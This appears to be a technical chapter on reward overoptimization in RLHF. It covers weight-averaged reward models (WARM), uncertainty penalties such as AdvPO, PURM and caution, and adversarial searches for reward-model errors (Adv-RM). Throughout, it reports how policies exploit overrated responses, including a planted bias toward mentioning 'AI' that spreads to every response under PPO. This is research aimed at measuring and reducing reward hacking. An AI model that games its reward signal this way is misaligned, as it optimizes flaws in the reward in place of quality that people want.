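An ensemble of six reward models has to score every response six times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), short for weight averaged reward models, reduces this to once by averaging the six models' weights to make a single model before scoring. The weights are the parameters that training adjusts.

### From several models to one

The designer starts with one pretrained language model, fine-tunes it on good example answers and adds a scoring layer. The designer then trains only this layer at first, because fine-tuning the whole network with a random scoring layer would distort features the network had already learned.

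Next, the designer fine-tunes M copies of this model on the same comparisons, with the data in a different order and slightly different settings for each copy. Ramé and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the dropout rate, the share of the network's units switched off at random during training. They also started the copies from different points in the supervised fine-tuning run, after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps.

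Finally, the designer averages the parameters φ₁, …, φ_M of the fine-tuned copies:

φ̄ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

Each weight in the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the M copies. The merged model is the same size as a single reward model and takes the same amount of compute to run.

### When parameters can be averaged

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one, even if both networks work perfectly. Take a tiny network with two units, whose output for an input x is

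v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x).

With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the output is always x. With w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), the output is also x, because this only swaps the two units. But averaging the two networks sets every parameter to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

Linear mode connectivity is the property that rules this out: every network on the straight line between two trained networks performs about as well as they do. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual measure, the loss barrier. For two models A and B with about the same loss L, it is

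max L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)),

where the maximum is over all λ between 0 and 1. The models are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero.

WARM relies on starting its reward models from the same pretrained parameters, which usually keeps the barrier low. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) describes a ResNet-50 experiment in which two copies trained from the same pretrained parameters had no barrier between them, while two copies trained from scratch had one even when they began with the same random parameters. This is probably because pretraining puts both copies in one bowl-shaped region of the loss and fine-tuning keeps them there. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) also suggests that averaging should work within such a region but probably won't work across separate ones. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*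 (2026), the main alternative to a shared start is to reorder the units of separately trained networks until they match, which would undo the swap in the tiny example.

Ramé and colleagues checked the property for reward models by mixing the weights of two models in varying proportions. They tested the mixtures on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by policies other than those that produced the training data. The mixtures were at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, taken in the same proportions. The gains were small, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

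### Averaging parameters and averaging scores

If the fine-tuned models are close together, the merged model's score is nearly the mean of their scores. Near φ̄, the score that model i gives a response is approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · (φᵢ − φ̄),

where g is the gradient of the score at φ̄. The differences φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero, so averaging over the models leaves only r(φ̄). To this approximation, WARM is a cheap version of the ensemble mean.

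The remaining difference depends on curvature. *Model soups* (2022) analyses this difference for classifiers and finds that upward curvature in the loss between two models favours averaging their parameters over averaging their predictions. The approximation behind this result was less reliable for models trained with a high learning rate.

Ramé and colleagues explain the gap differently, using a simplified two-layer network. The first layer extracts features from the response, and the second converts them into a score. Each run either learns a feature fully, in both layers, or doesn't learn it at all. If p is the share of runs that learn a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature an influence of p. Averaging the parameters scales the feature by p in each layer, so its influence is p². With six runs, this gives the following values.

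| Runs that learned the feature | Influence when averaging scores | Influence when averaging parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

In a network with L layers, the influence would be p to the power L. A feature that only one run learned is often something it memorized, such as a detail that happens to explain a mislabelled comparison. Averaging the parameters weakens such features, but it would also weaken a real sign of quality that is hard to learn and turns up in only half the runs. The derivation also assumes that features don't overlap, which is unlikely to hold in a real language model.

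To test this account, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared averaging weights with averaging scores. On the comparisons with swapped labels, the merged models reproduced the wrong label less often than the averaged scores did, by up to roughly 6 percentage points, so they had memorized less. They did slightly worse on the correctly labelled training comparisons, equally well or better on held-out comparisons from the same source, and better on summaries from new policies. The p² argument predicts this pattern, but the advantage on new policies, which matters most for optimization, was at most about 2 points.

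### Results under optimization

The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, and a large language model, PaLM-L, labelled the comparisons in place of people. Ramé and colleagues trained ten small reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 pairs, and merged the best two, the best six or all ten. They measured the results by a control reward and by win rates. The control reward came from a larger, separately pretrained reward model that was 80.1% accurate on the same pairs. For the win rates, PaLM-L chose the better of two summaries. Because PaLM-L had also labelled the training data, it had much the same role as the gold model of Gao and colleagues, and the win rates don't show what people would prefer.

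Under best-of-n, with n up to 1,000, the merged models chose summaries with a higher control reward than those chosen by the best single model or by the mean score of the best two. The gain over the best single model reached roughly 0.35 points with clean labels and 0.6 with a quarter of the labels swapped, while the control reward ranged from about 3 to 7. Summaries chosen by the six-model merger beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. The results kept improving as n grew, so these runs had little overoptimization to remove.

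Reinforcement learning did produce overoptimization. The control reward rose and then collapsed, and the collapse came early for policies trained on a single reward model or on the mean score of two. Merging the weights of two models raised the control reward and delayed the collapse, and merging six improved both further. Merging all ten delayed the collapse still more but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate.

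After 3,500 training steps, the policy trained on a reward model merged from six others beat the initial policy in 99.8% of comparisons and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4%. The best KL penalty weight was lower for WARM than for a single reward model, because the merged score stayed useful further from the reference policy.

The 79.4% figure compares six models with one, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from merging. Ramé and colleagues limited the ensemble to two members because of the computation it required, and never compared six merged models with the mean score of the same six. Merging two models was clearly better than averaging their scores under reinforcement learning, but the mean score of six might have achieved a large part of the six-model gain, since the two methods agree to a first approximation.

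### Why WARM is not a conservative reward

WARM does not penalize uncertainty. In an earlier example, three ensemble members scored a response 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so worst-case optimization gives it 1.0. A model made by averaging their weights would score it near their mean of 2.17, or somewhat lower if the 4.0 came from a feature that only the first model had learned. The merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement from which to calculate a penalty.

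WARM's nearest counterpart in strategic classification is putting less weight on features that are easy to fake. But WARM reduces a feature's influence only if some of the runs did not learn it, however easy the feature is to fake. Averaging therefore helps when the features a policy can fake differ between runs. Length is easy to fake, but if every run relies on it, p = 1 and its influence doesn't fall. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce such a bias.

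This limitation is harder to escape because weight averaging needs models that start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced shared errors by starting the members of an ensemble from different pretrained models, whose parameters can't simply be averaged.

### A test with a bias in the preference data

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on deliberately biased comparisons. They first trained a policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B, so that the quality of its responses correlated with an irrelevant feature. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half its responses were helpful and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the other half were poor or harmful and did not mention it.

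They then drew four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a training comparison. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the comparisons, while only the rejected one did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it preferred the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time when the content was otherwise similar. When people chose the best and worst responses to 1,000 prompts, the imbalance was similar, at 36.1% against 1.3%.

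The team trained reward models on these comparisons and optimized the policy with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, the share of responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. They also tried WARM and two other designs meant to resist reward hacking, InfoRM and RRM. InfoRM is designed to discard information about a response that doesn't help predict the preference. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing response was written for a different prompt, so that irrelevant features appear more evenly among winners and losers. The table also gives results from a separate test on 1,000 pairs of responses that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI". The win rates are against the starting policy, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

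| Reward model | Scored the "AI" version higher | Highest share mentioning "AI" under PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | above 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

The bias grew under all three, and fastest under WARM. In the matched pairs, the ordinary reward model scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time, and WARM did so even more often. The average lead was almost the same, at 0.64 points for WARM and 0.61 for the ordinary model. But WARM's scores varied less overall, with a standard deviation of 0.97 compared with 1.68, so a lead of that size could decide more pairs. The p² argument may explain this. Every run learned from the same comparisons that "AI" goes with better responses, so the word kept its full influence after averaging, while features that differed between runs lost influence. Averaging cannot remove an error that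 every run shares, and it can increase that error's relative effect on the scores by weakening other features.

InfoRM's training gave it no incentive to discard the word either, because the word did help to predict the preference. RRM's extra data reduced the imbalance to 10.3% against 4.1%, which may be why RRM had the weakest bias in the matched pairs.

The growth under PPO is not entirely the reward models' fault. This policy's good responses were mostly the ones that mentioned "AI", so selecting for quality also selected for the word. Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-n increased the bias even with four outside reward models that preferred the version without "AI" in matched pairs. WARM's policy also improved the most, so part of its faster growth in bias probably reflects more effective optimization of quality. (WARM doesn't always have that advantage: in *Information-Theoretic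 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), GPT-4 preferred policies trained with InfoRM.)

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the reward model's contribution. The team trained two policies that lacked the link between quality and "AI", using ordinary reward models that had learned from the biased comparisons. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4%. With Llama-3.2-3B, it rose by only 4 percentage points, to 15.0%. A faulty reward model can thus spread a bias by itself, though far less than in the main experiment. It is not known whether ordinary training ever produces a policy that links quality and bias as strongly as the one in the main experiment.

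### Choosing what to merge

Six is a reasonable number of models to merge. It gave the highest win rate in Ramé and colleagues' experiments, and *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) also used six models for its WARM baseline. The designer should add the models in order of their accuracy on responses unlike the training data, starting with the most accurate. This rule was reliable when Ramé and colleagues compared several orders.

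The runs should differ, but only mildly. Ramé and colleagues used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and dropout rates of 5% and 10%. Starting from a very early point in supervised fine-tuning makes a reward model much less accurate, while merging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run brings too little variety. A simple check is to merge two models and measure the accuracy of the merged model. If it is lower than the average accuracy of the original two, they are not linearly connected and shouldn't be merged.

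Reward models trained with different settings may still make the same errors, as Afrin and Shihab point out for ensembles. To reduce a bias in the comparisons by averaging, the models need to be trained on different comparisons. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models trained on data from different groups of labelers, but they did not test this. The p² argument predicts that a preference for long answers would fade if only one group held it, but remain if all the groups did.

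WARM saves resources during optimization, when the reward model has to score every response the policy produces, but not during training, since six models still need six fine-tuning runs. At two bytes per parameter, six separate reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up 84 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for the merged model. A designer who keeps the separate models on disk can still run them on an occasional sample of the policy's responses to see where they disagree.

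## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A merged reward model gives one score and no disagreement, so a designer who wants a conservative reward from a single model needs another sign that a score may be too high. Given such an estimate of uncertainty, u(x, y), the conservative reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y),

with a weight λ that the designer sets. Uncertainty-weighted optimization is the case in which u is the variance of an ensemble.

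### When the penalty is safe

Let δ be the overestimate, the score minus the true reward. The penalty is safe if λu is at least as large as δ for every response the policy reaches, because the penalized score then never exceeds the true reward.

A huge penalty would meet this condition and still be useless. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore also require the penalized score to stay close to the true reward for good responses. If ŷ is the response with the highest penalized score and y* is the best response, then

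true reward of y* − true reward of ŷ ≤ [λu(y*) − δ(y*)] − [λu(ŷ) − δ(ŷ)].

If the penalty is safe, the second bracket is at least zero, so the loss is at most the first bracket, which is the amount by which the penalty exceeds the overestimate on the best response.

Suppose response P has a true reward of 2 and a score of 2, while response Q has a true reward of 1 and a score of 3. Subtracting a penalty of 1 from both scores leaves Q one point ahead, as before. Subtracting a penalty of 2.5 from Q's score alone puts P ahead, 2 to 0.5.

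Now suppose the penalty is unrelated to the error, and a separate coin toss for each response decides whether it loses 2.5 points. P wins only when Q is penalized and P is not, which happens a quarter of the time. But P would win just as often if Q deserved its 3 points. A penalty uncorrelated with the error only adds noise, which weakens selection equally whether the score is right or wrong.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

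The network inside a reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features f(x, y), and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the features as reliable, because they come largely from pretraining, and the weights φ as uncertain, because only the preference data determine them. Their measure of uncertainty is

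u(x, y) = b · √(fᵀ M⁻¹ f),

where b sets the width of the confidence region. The matrix M is the sum of f fᵀ over all the responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal.

Suppose there are only two features and the constant is 1. In the preference data, 99 responses have only the first feature and 3 have only the second, each with strength 1. M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with only the second has 0.5b. The designer computes M⁻¹ once, and calculating each response's uncertainty then takes little more computation than calculating its score.

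Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the score differs from the true reward by at most u plus a constant, with high probability. That would make the penalty nearly safe with λ = 1. But real networks are finite. M also counts a feature as well covered even if both responses in every pair share it, although comparisons carry information only about features that differ between the two responses.

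Their method, AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization), does not subtract u from each response. It looks for the single set of weights within the confidence region that makes the whole policy look worst. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of a set of acceptable reference responses, such as human-written ones. The policy's worst-case lead over the reference responses is then

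φ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

At each PPO step, the designer samples responses, computes g, uses a formula to find the worst weights, and scores the responses with those weights.

This is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose the policy alternates between two responses whose features differ from the reference average by (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each looks uncertain on its own, but g is zero because any error in the weights that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount. If the policy starts to favour one of them, g grows and the penalty applies again.

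In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models, the gold score rose and then fell under PPO. Under AdvPO it stayed high, and the policy stayed close to the reference policy. The estimated uncertainty rose with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with that gap on Reddit summaries, even with two more models added.

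The team then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4's judgements were sensitive to the order of the responses, so the team combined them with human labels. In each comparison in the table, the remaining results were mostly ties.

| AdvPO against | HH-RLHF, win and loss | TL;DR, win and loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
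| Penalty on each response, same uncertainty measure | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Penalty from three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43.0%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| Penalty from five LoRA adapters | 65.5%, 19.0% | 84%, 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

The second row best measures what the worst-case weights add, because both policies used reference responses. On TL;DR, the lead in that row is 16 points, compared with 57 over ordinary PPO, so much of the gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, which were high-quality in that dataset. The third row does not isolate the benefit of a policy-wide worst case, because the per-response version, as described, had no reference responses.

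### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A reward model can also learn to report its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the model two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treat the reward as normally distributed around μ. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

average of σ(z), with z normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂².

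During training, the method, called PURM, estimates this average by sampling values of z and maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, so it needs no labels beyond the usual comparisons.

The model learns s through the curve of σ. If the preferred response leads by two points with no spread in z, the predicted probability is 88%. A standard deviation of 2 in z lowers it to about 78%, so training shrinks the spread on pairs the model ranks correctly. If the preferred response trails by two points, the same spread raises the probability from 12% to about 22%, so training widens the spread on pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

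Sun and colleagues found that penalizing s itself worked less well than penalizing overlap. They measure the overlap between two responses' reward distributions by the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

√(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))),

which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for well-separated ones. The uncertainty u is the response's average overlap with the other responses scored so far in training.

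This measure can fail on the responses that matter most, because a badly overrated response with a narrow spread can incur a smaller penalty than an ordinary one. Suppose the other responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with the same standard deviation and a mean of 1 overlaps them by 0.88, but one with a mean of 4 overlaps them by only 0.14. If the second response's standard deviation were 3, the overlap would be 0.52. The protection therefore depends on the model assigning a larger s to unfamiliar responses.

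PURM's uncertainty estimate seems to have worked as intended in tests. Its average uncertainty was lower on ordinary chat than on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, whereas an ensemble's disagreement was about the same on all of them. As more of the training labels were reversed, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. It should fall at that point, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent again.

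For the main comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on HH-RLHF prompts, using reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The ensembles had five members. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. Before training, the policy won 14.6% of the time.

| Reward | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
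| Ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Yan and colleagues' robust reward | 832 | 40.7% |
| RRM | 576 | 49.2% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the peak, while PURM also raised the peak, by 5.6 points over the ordinary reward model. It is less certain that PURM delayed the decline longer than the ensembles did. All the step counts are multiples of 64, so the evaluations were probably 64 steps apart, which would put PURM's peak only one evaluation later.

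### Penalizing unfamiliar responses in best-of-n

Yu and colleagues use a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, and take the prediction error as an estimate of how unfamiliar a response is. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching states it predicts badly.

The designer freezes the reward model and chooses one of its layers as the target. The language model then answers a set of training prompts, and a separate predictor network learns to reproduce the target layer's output on those answers. This training needs no labels. For a new response, the penalty is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the target layer's. It should be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. Best-of-n then returns the response with the highest penalized score.

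A more accurate predictor is not necessarily better. The full-size predictors had about half the error of the lightweight ones on the features, but with n = 512, the answers selected with them were right 78% to 80% of the time, compared with 81% to 82% for the lightweight ones. A predictor that generalizes too well also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer marks them as unfamiliar.

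The team tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three benchmarks where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The team trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

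| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak and reduced the fall after it from 7.7 points to 1.5. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. A penalty can correct a reward model's scores only if they are mostly right.

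In one of the team's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer also did not use the required answer format, so some of the gain may come from favouring responses in the usual format.

### Adapters, support and coverage

To make LoRA adapters differ more, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* stacks their weight matrices and rewards a high ratio of the stacked matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. For two adapters with one row each, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular and equally long.

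The penalty is the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores. On Reddit summaries, the gold score fell during training when the team used the mean score of five adapters as the reward, but it did not fall when they also subtracted this penalty. They kept the KL penalty too, but argue that it is weak against bad responses. Although the KL penalty is never negative on average, it is negative for any single response that the policy has made rarer. If the reward model overrates a bad response that has become rarer, that response can gain from both the reward and the KL term.

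All these penalties also lower the scores of familiar responses a little. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this. Its reward model keeps its language-model output and learns to predict the next token in its training responses. If the policy picks a token that this prediction rules out, the critic in PPO assigns that choice the lowest possible value. Every other token keeps its ordinary value, so λ is in effect zero inside the region the training data support and prohibitive outside it.

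The boundary separates more reliable scores from less reliable ones. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. With proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising under this method, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, led to overoptimization. But the proxy was wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons, and the method doesn't correct those errors.

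Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a penalty from how far the reference policy covers the responses a new policy produces. For a policy π, they define coverage as

C(π) = average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π,

which is 1 for the reference policy and grows as π concentrates on rarer responses. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average overestimate under π is at most √C(π) · ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.2 for a coverage of 4 and 1 for a coverage of 100. For any β, this bound is in turn at most

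β · C(π)/2 + ε²/(2β).

A penalty of β · C(π)/2 is therefore safe for the policy as a whole, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best.

The policy that maximizes the average score minus this penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max{0, r(x, y) − m}/β,

where m makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses scoring below m get no probability, and above m the probability rises in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. In the earlier political example, the KL-penalized policy with β = 1 produced the overrated nonsense 87% of the time. This formula, also with β = 1, does so about 1% of the time.

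To sample from this policy, the designer draws n responses from the reference policy and uses them to estimate m. The designer then draws a second batch, accepts each response with probability proportional to max{0, r − m}, and returns the first one accepted. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the best β and enough samples, the policy's true reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times √C(π*) · ε. No method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor. The guarantee continues to hold as n grows, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-n contains a term that grows as √n · ε.

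The guarantee covers the worst case, and the method can be too cautious when the errors are milder. Yu and colleagues note that it often fails to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The method's practical advantage is that a designer can use more computation without needing to guess where the decline begins.

### Choosing the weight

If the penalty weight is too low, the true reward falls late in training, or at large n, while the penalized score still rises. If it is too high, the policy stays near the reference policy and gains little by either measure, because it rejects good but unusual responses along with the overrated ones. Sun and colleagues saw both problems when they varied the weight λ in PURM. With λ = 0, PURM did about as well as an ordinary reward model. It did best with λ = 10, and with λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

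In the experiment with LoRA adapters, the penalty lowered the reward model's score but raised the gold score, so a lower score from the reward model does not by itself mean that the penalty's weight is too high.

Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in best-of-n on GSM8K after putting the score and the penalty on the same scale. A weight of 0 uses only the reward model, and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty. They also tested a penalty whose predictor was trained to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at n = 512 for each weight.

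| Penalty and measure | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model features, peak | 78.9% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Reward-model features, n = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random network, peak | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Random network, n = 512 | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

The random-network penalty behaves much like the coin toss. It reduces the final decline somewhat, but every increase in its weight lowers the peak. The informative penalty improves both the peak and the final result up to a weight of 0.8. A designer can therefore test an uncertainty estimate by raising the penalty's weight. If every increase improves the final result but lowers the peak, the estimate probably contains little information about the error.

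Peak accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between low penalty weights. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 increases peak accuracy by 2 points but final accuracy by 7.7, so the designer should compare weights at the strongest optimization the system will face.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives a formula for the penalty weight λ, which would replace searching for a value. For normally distributed rewards, its softer worst case is exactly a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), where β is the KL weight. This is a doubtful default when β is small. At β = 0.1, λ is 5, and response B from the earlier ensemble example, with scores of 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0, would get −6.4, far below its lowest score. Coste and colleagues had good results with λ = 0.5, but the formula gives 50 at their KL weight of 0.01. The formula also needs an accurate variance, and with five ensemble members the typical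 error in the estimated variance is about 71%. *A Unifying Lens* does allow the penalty to be set separately from the KL weight.

The safety condition suggests a more direct way to choose λ. The designer collects responses from an optimized policy, uses human ratings or a verifier to measure how much the reward model overestimates each one, and finds the smallest λ for which λu is at least as large as the overestimate in nearly all cases. If an overestimate of 1 point typically comes with an uncertainty of 0.5, λ should be about 2. If some responses have large overestimates and almost no uncertainty, no reasonable λ will make the penalty large enough, and the designer needs a different measure of uncertainty.

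### A bar that varies with the evidence

With a penalty, a response beats a familiar alternative only if its score is higher by more than λ times its extra uncertainty. This is like raising the threshold by a different amount for each response. The school in the admissions example raised its threshold equally for everyone because all applicants could move equally far. If it had known that some could move further than others, it could have set a higher threshold for only those applicants. The penalty similarly raises the threshold more for responses whose scores could be further above their true reward.

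The penalty also counts against good responses that are unusual, much as the higher cut-off burdened qualified applicants. Suppose a familiar answer scores 2 with no uncertainty, and λ = 2. An unusual answer with an uncertainty of 0.8 then needs a score above 3.6 to win, so one that correctly scores 3 loses to the familiar answer.

The designer can lower this bar by collecting data, which the school's applicants cannot do. In the two-feature example, twelve more labelled responses with the rare feature would raise its entry in M from 4 to 16 and cut its uncertainty from 0.5b to 0.25b. The KL penalty also sets a higher bar for unusual responses, but that bar depends only on how rare they are under the reference policy, so new comparisons do not lower it.

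## Training the reward model against a search for its errors

New comparisons can reduce a penalty on unusual responses, but many of them cover responses that the reward model already scores correctly. A designer can choose more useful data with adversarial training, which means searching for responses that the reward model overrates and retraining it on them.

The designer simulates the reaction to a rule and then refits the rule, as in Levanon and Rosenfeld's training on anticipated responses. An unqualified applicant who buys books is still unqualified, so a classifier's designer can keep the original label. But a response that a search has just produced has no label, so a reward model's designer needs some way to establish that it is bad.

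Iterated RLHF, which Wolf and colleagues studied, avoids both the simulation and the missing labels, but the designer has to collect new feedback on the policy's real responses in every round.

### Attackers and strategic subjects

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes both attackers and strategic subjects with a utility u(y, ŷ), where y is the correct label and ŷ is the classifier's label. The opponent alters the input, within set limits, to maximize u. An attacker's utility is 1 whenever ŷ differs from y, while that of a strategic subject such as an applicant is 1 whenever ŷ is "accept", regardless of y.

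Training a classifier against an attacker prepares it for the worst of all possible opponent utilities, which reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, an ordinary classifier labelled 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly and an adversarially trained one 79.8%. The adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell to 45.5% against an attacker, but only to 69.9% on average against opponents who gained from just one wrong label per class. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore recommend training against a chosen set of plausible utilities. A smaller set preserves more accuracy but gives less protection if the opponent's true utility lies outside it.

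Like a strategic subject, a policy in training will find bad responses that the reward model overrates, but it has no incentive to find good responses that the reward model underrates. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for both kinds of error, so it simulates an attacker rather than a policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models that judge a solution step by step, falls between the two. Its generator is rewarded for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, gets nothing for a wrong step that the reward model catches, and loses a point for a correct step. The generator therefore looks only for overrated steps, as a policy would, but unlike a policy it also avoids correct steps.

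A search that imitates the policy exactly can be slow to find errors, because many high-scoring responses are good. Rewarding the search for finding errors is faster, but it may find errors that the policy would never reach.

### A search guided by disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, reward the search for errors directly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model, with score R₁, and a second reward model, with score R₂. Both scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The team trains a language model, the adversarial policy, by reinforcement learning to maximize

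R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The threshold T is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. C is a constant large enough that a response below T always earns less than one above it. The adversarial policy therefore earns the most for responses that the target scores above T and the second model scores very low, so it searches for only this kind of error.

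The team set λ, the weight on the second model's score, between 8 and 12. Suppose one response scores 3 with the target and 1 with the second model, while another scores 0.5 and −1. With λ = 1, their rewards are 2 and 1.5, so the search favours the response that both models score higher. With λ = 10, the rewards are −7 and 10.5, so it favours the other response. The search's success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the team weighted both models equally, and to zero when they removed the threshold.

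The designer then turns the responses found by the search into training data. The designer keeps those that score above T and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average on ordinary responses. Each becomes the losing response in a new comparison, and the winner is a response from the starting model that the target scores above average. The designer adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trains a new reward model from scratch and searches again.

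No person labels these pairs, so their accuracy depends on whether disagreement between the two models indicates poor quality. In an experiment with a gold model, the correlation between R₁ − λR₂ and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. Disagreement was nearly useless for judging ordinary responses, as Gleave and Irving's results would suggest, but informative about the extreme responses the search produced.

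### How often the search succeeded, and what retraining changed

In the gold-model experiment, the target reward model had 8 billion parameters and the gold model had 70 billion. An attack met the strict criterion for success if the target scored the response above the average for ordinary responses while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and on every test prompt. A policy optimized against the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on only 3% of training prompts and 1% of test prompts. The policy's responses were often good, with minor faults such as too much formatting.

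The team also searched for errors in three published reward models that rank highly on RewardBench. The table shows how often human annotators preferred the response that the target reward model had scored lower, based on about 50 pairs per method.

| Target | Adv-RM | Overoptimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

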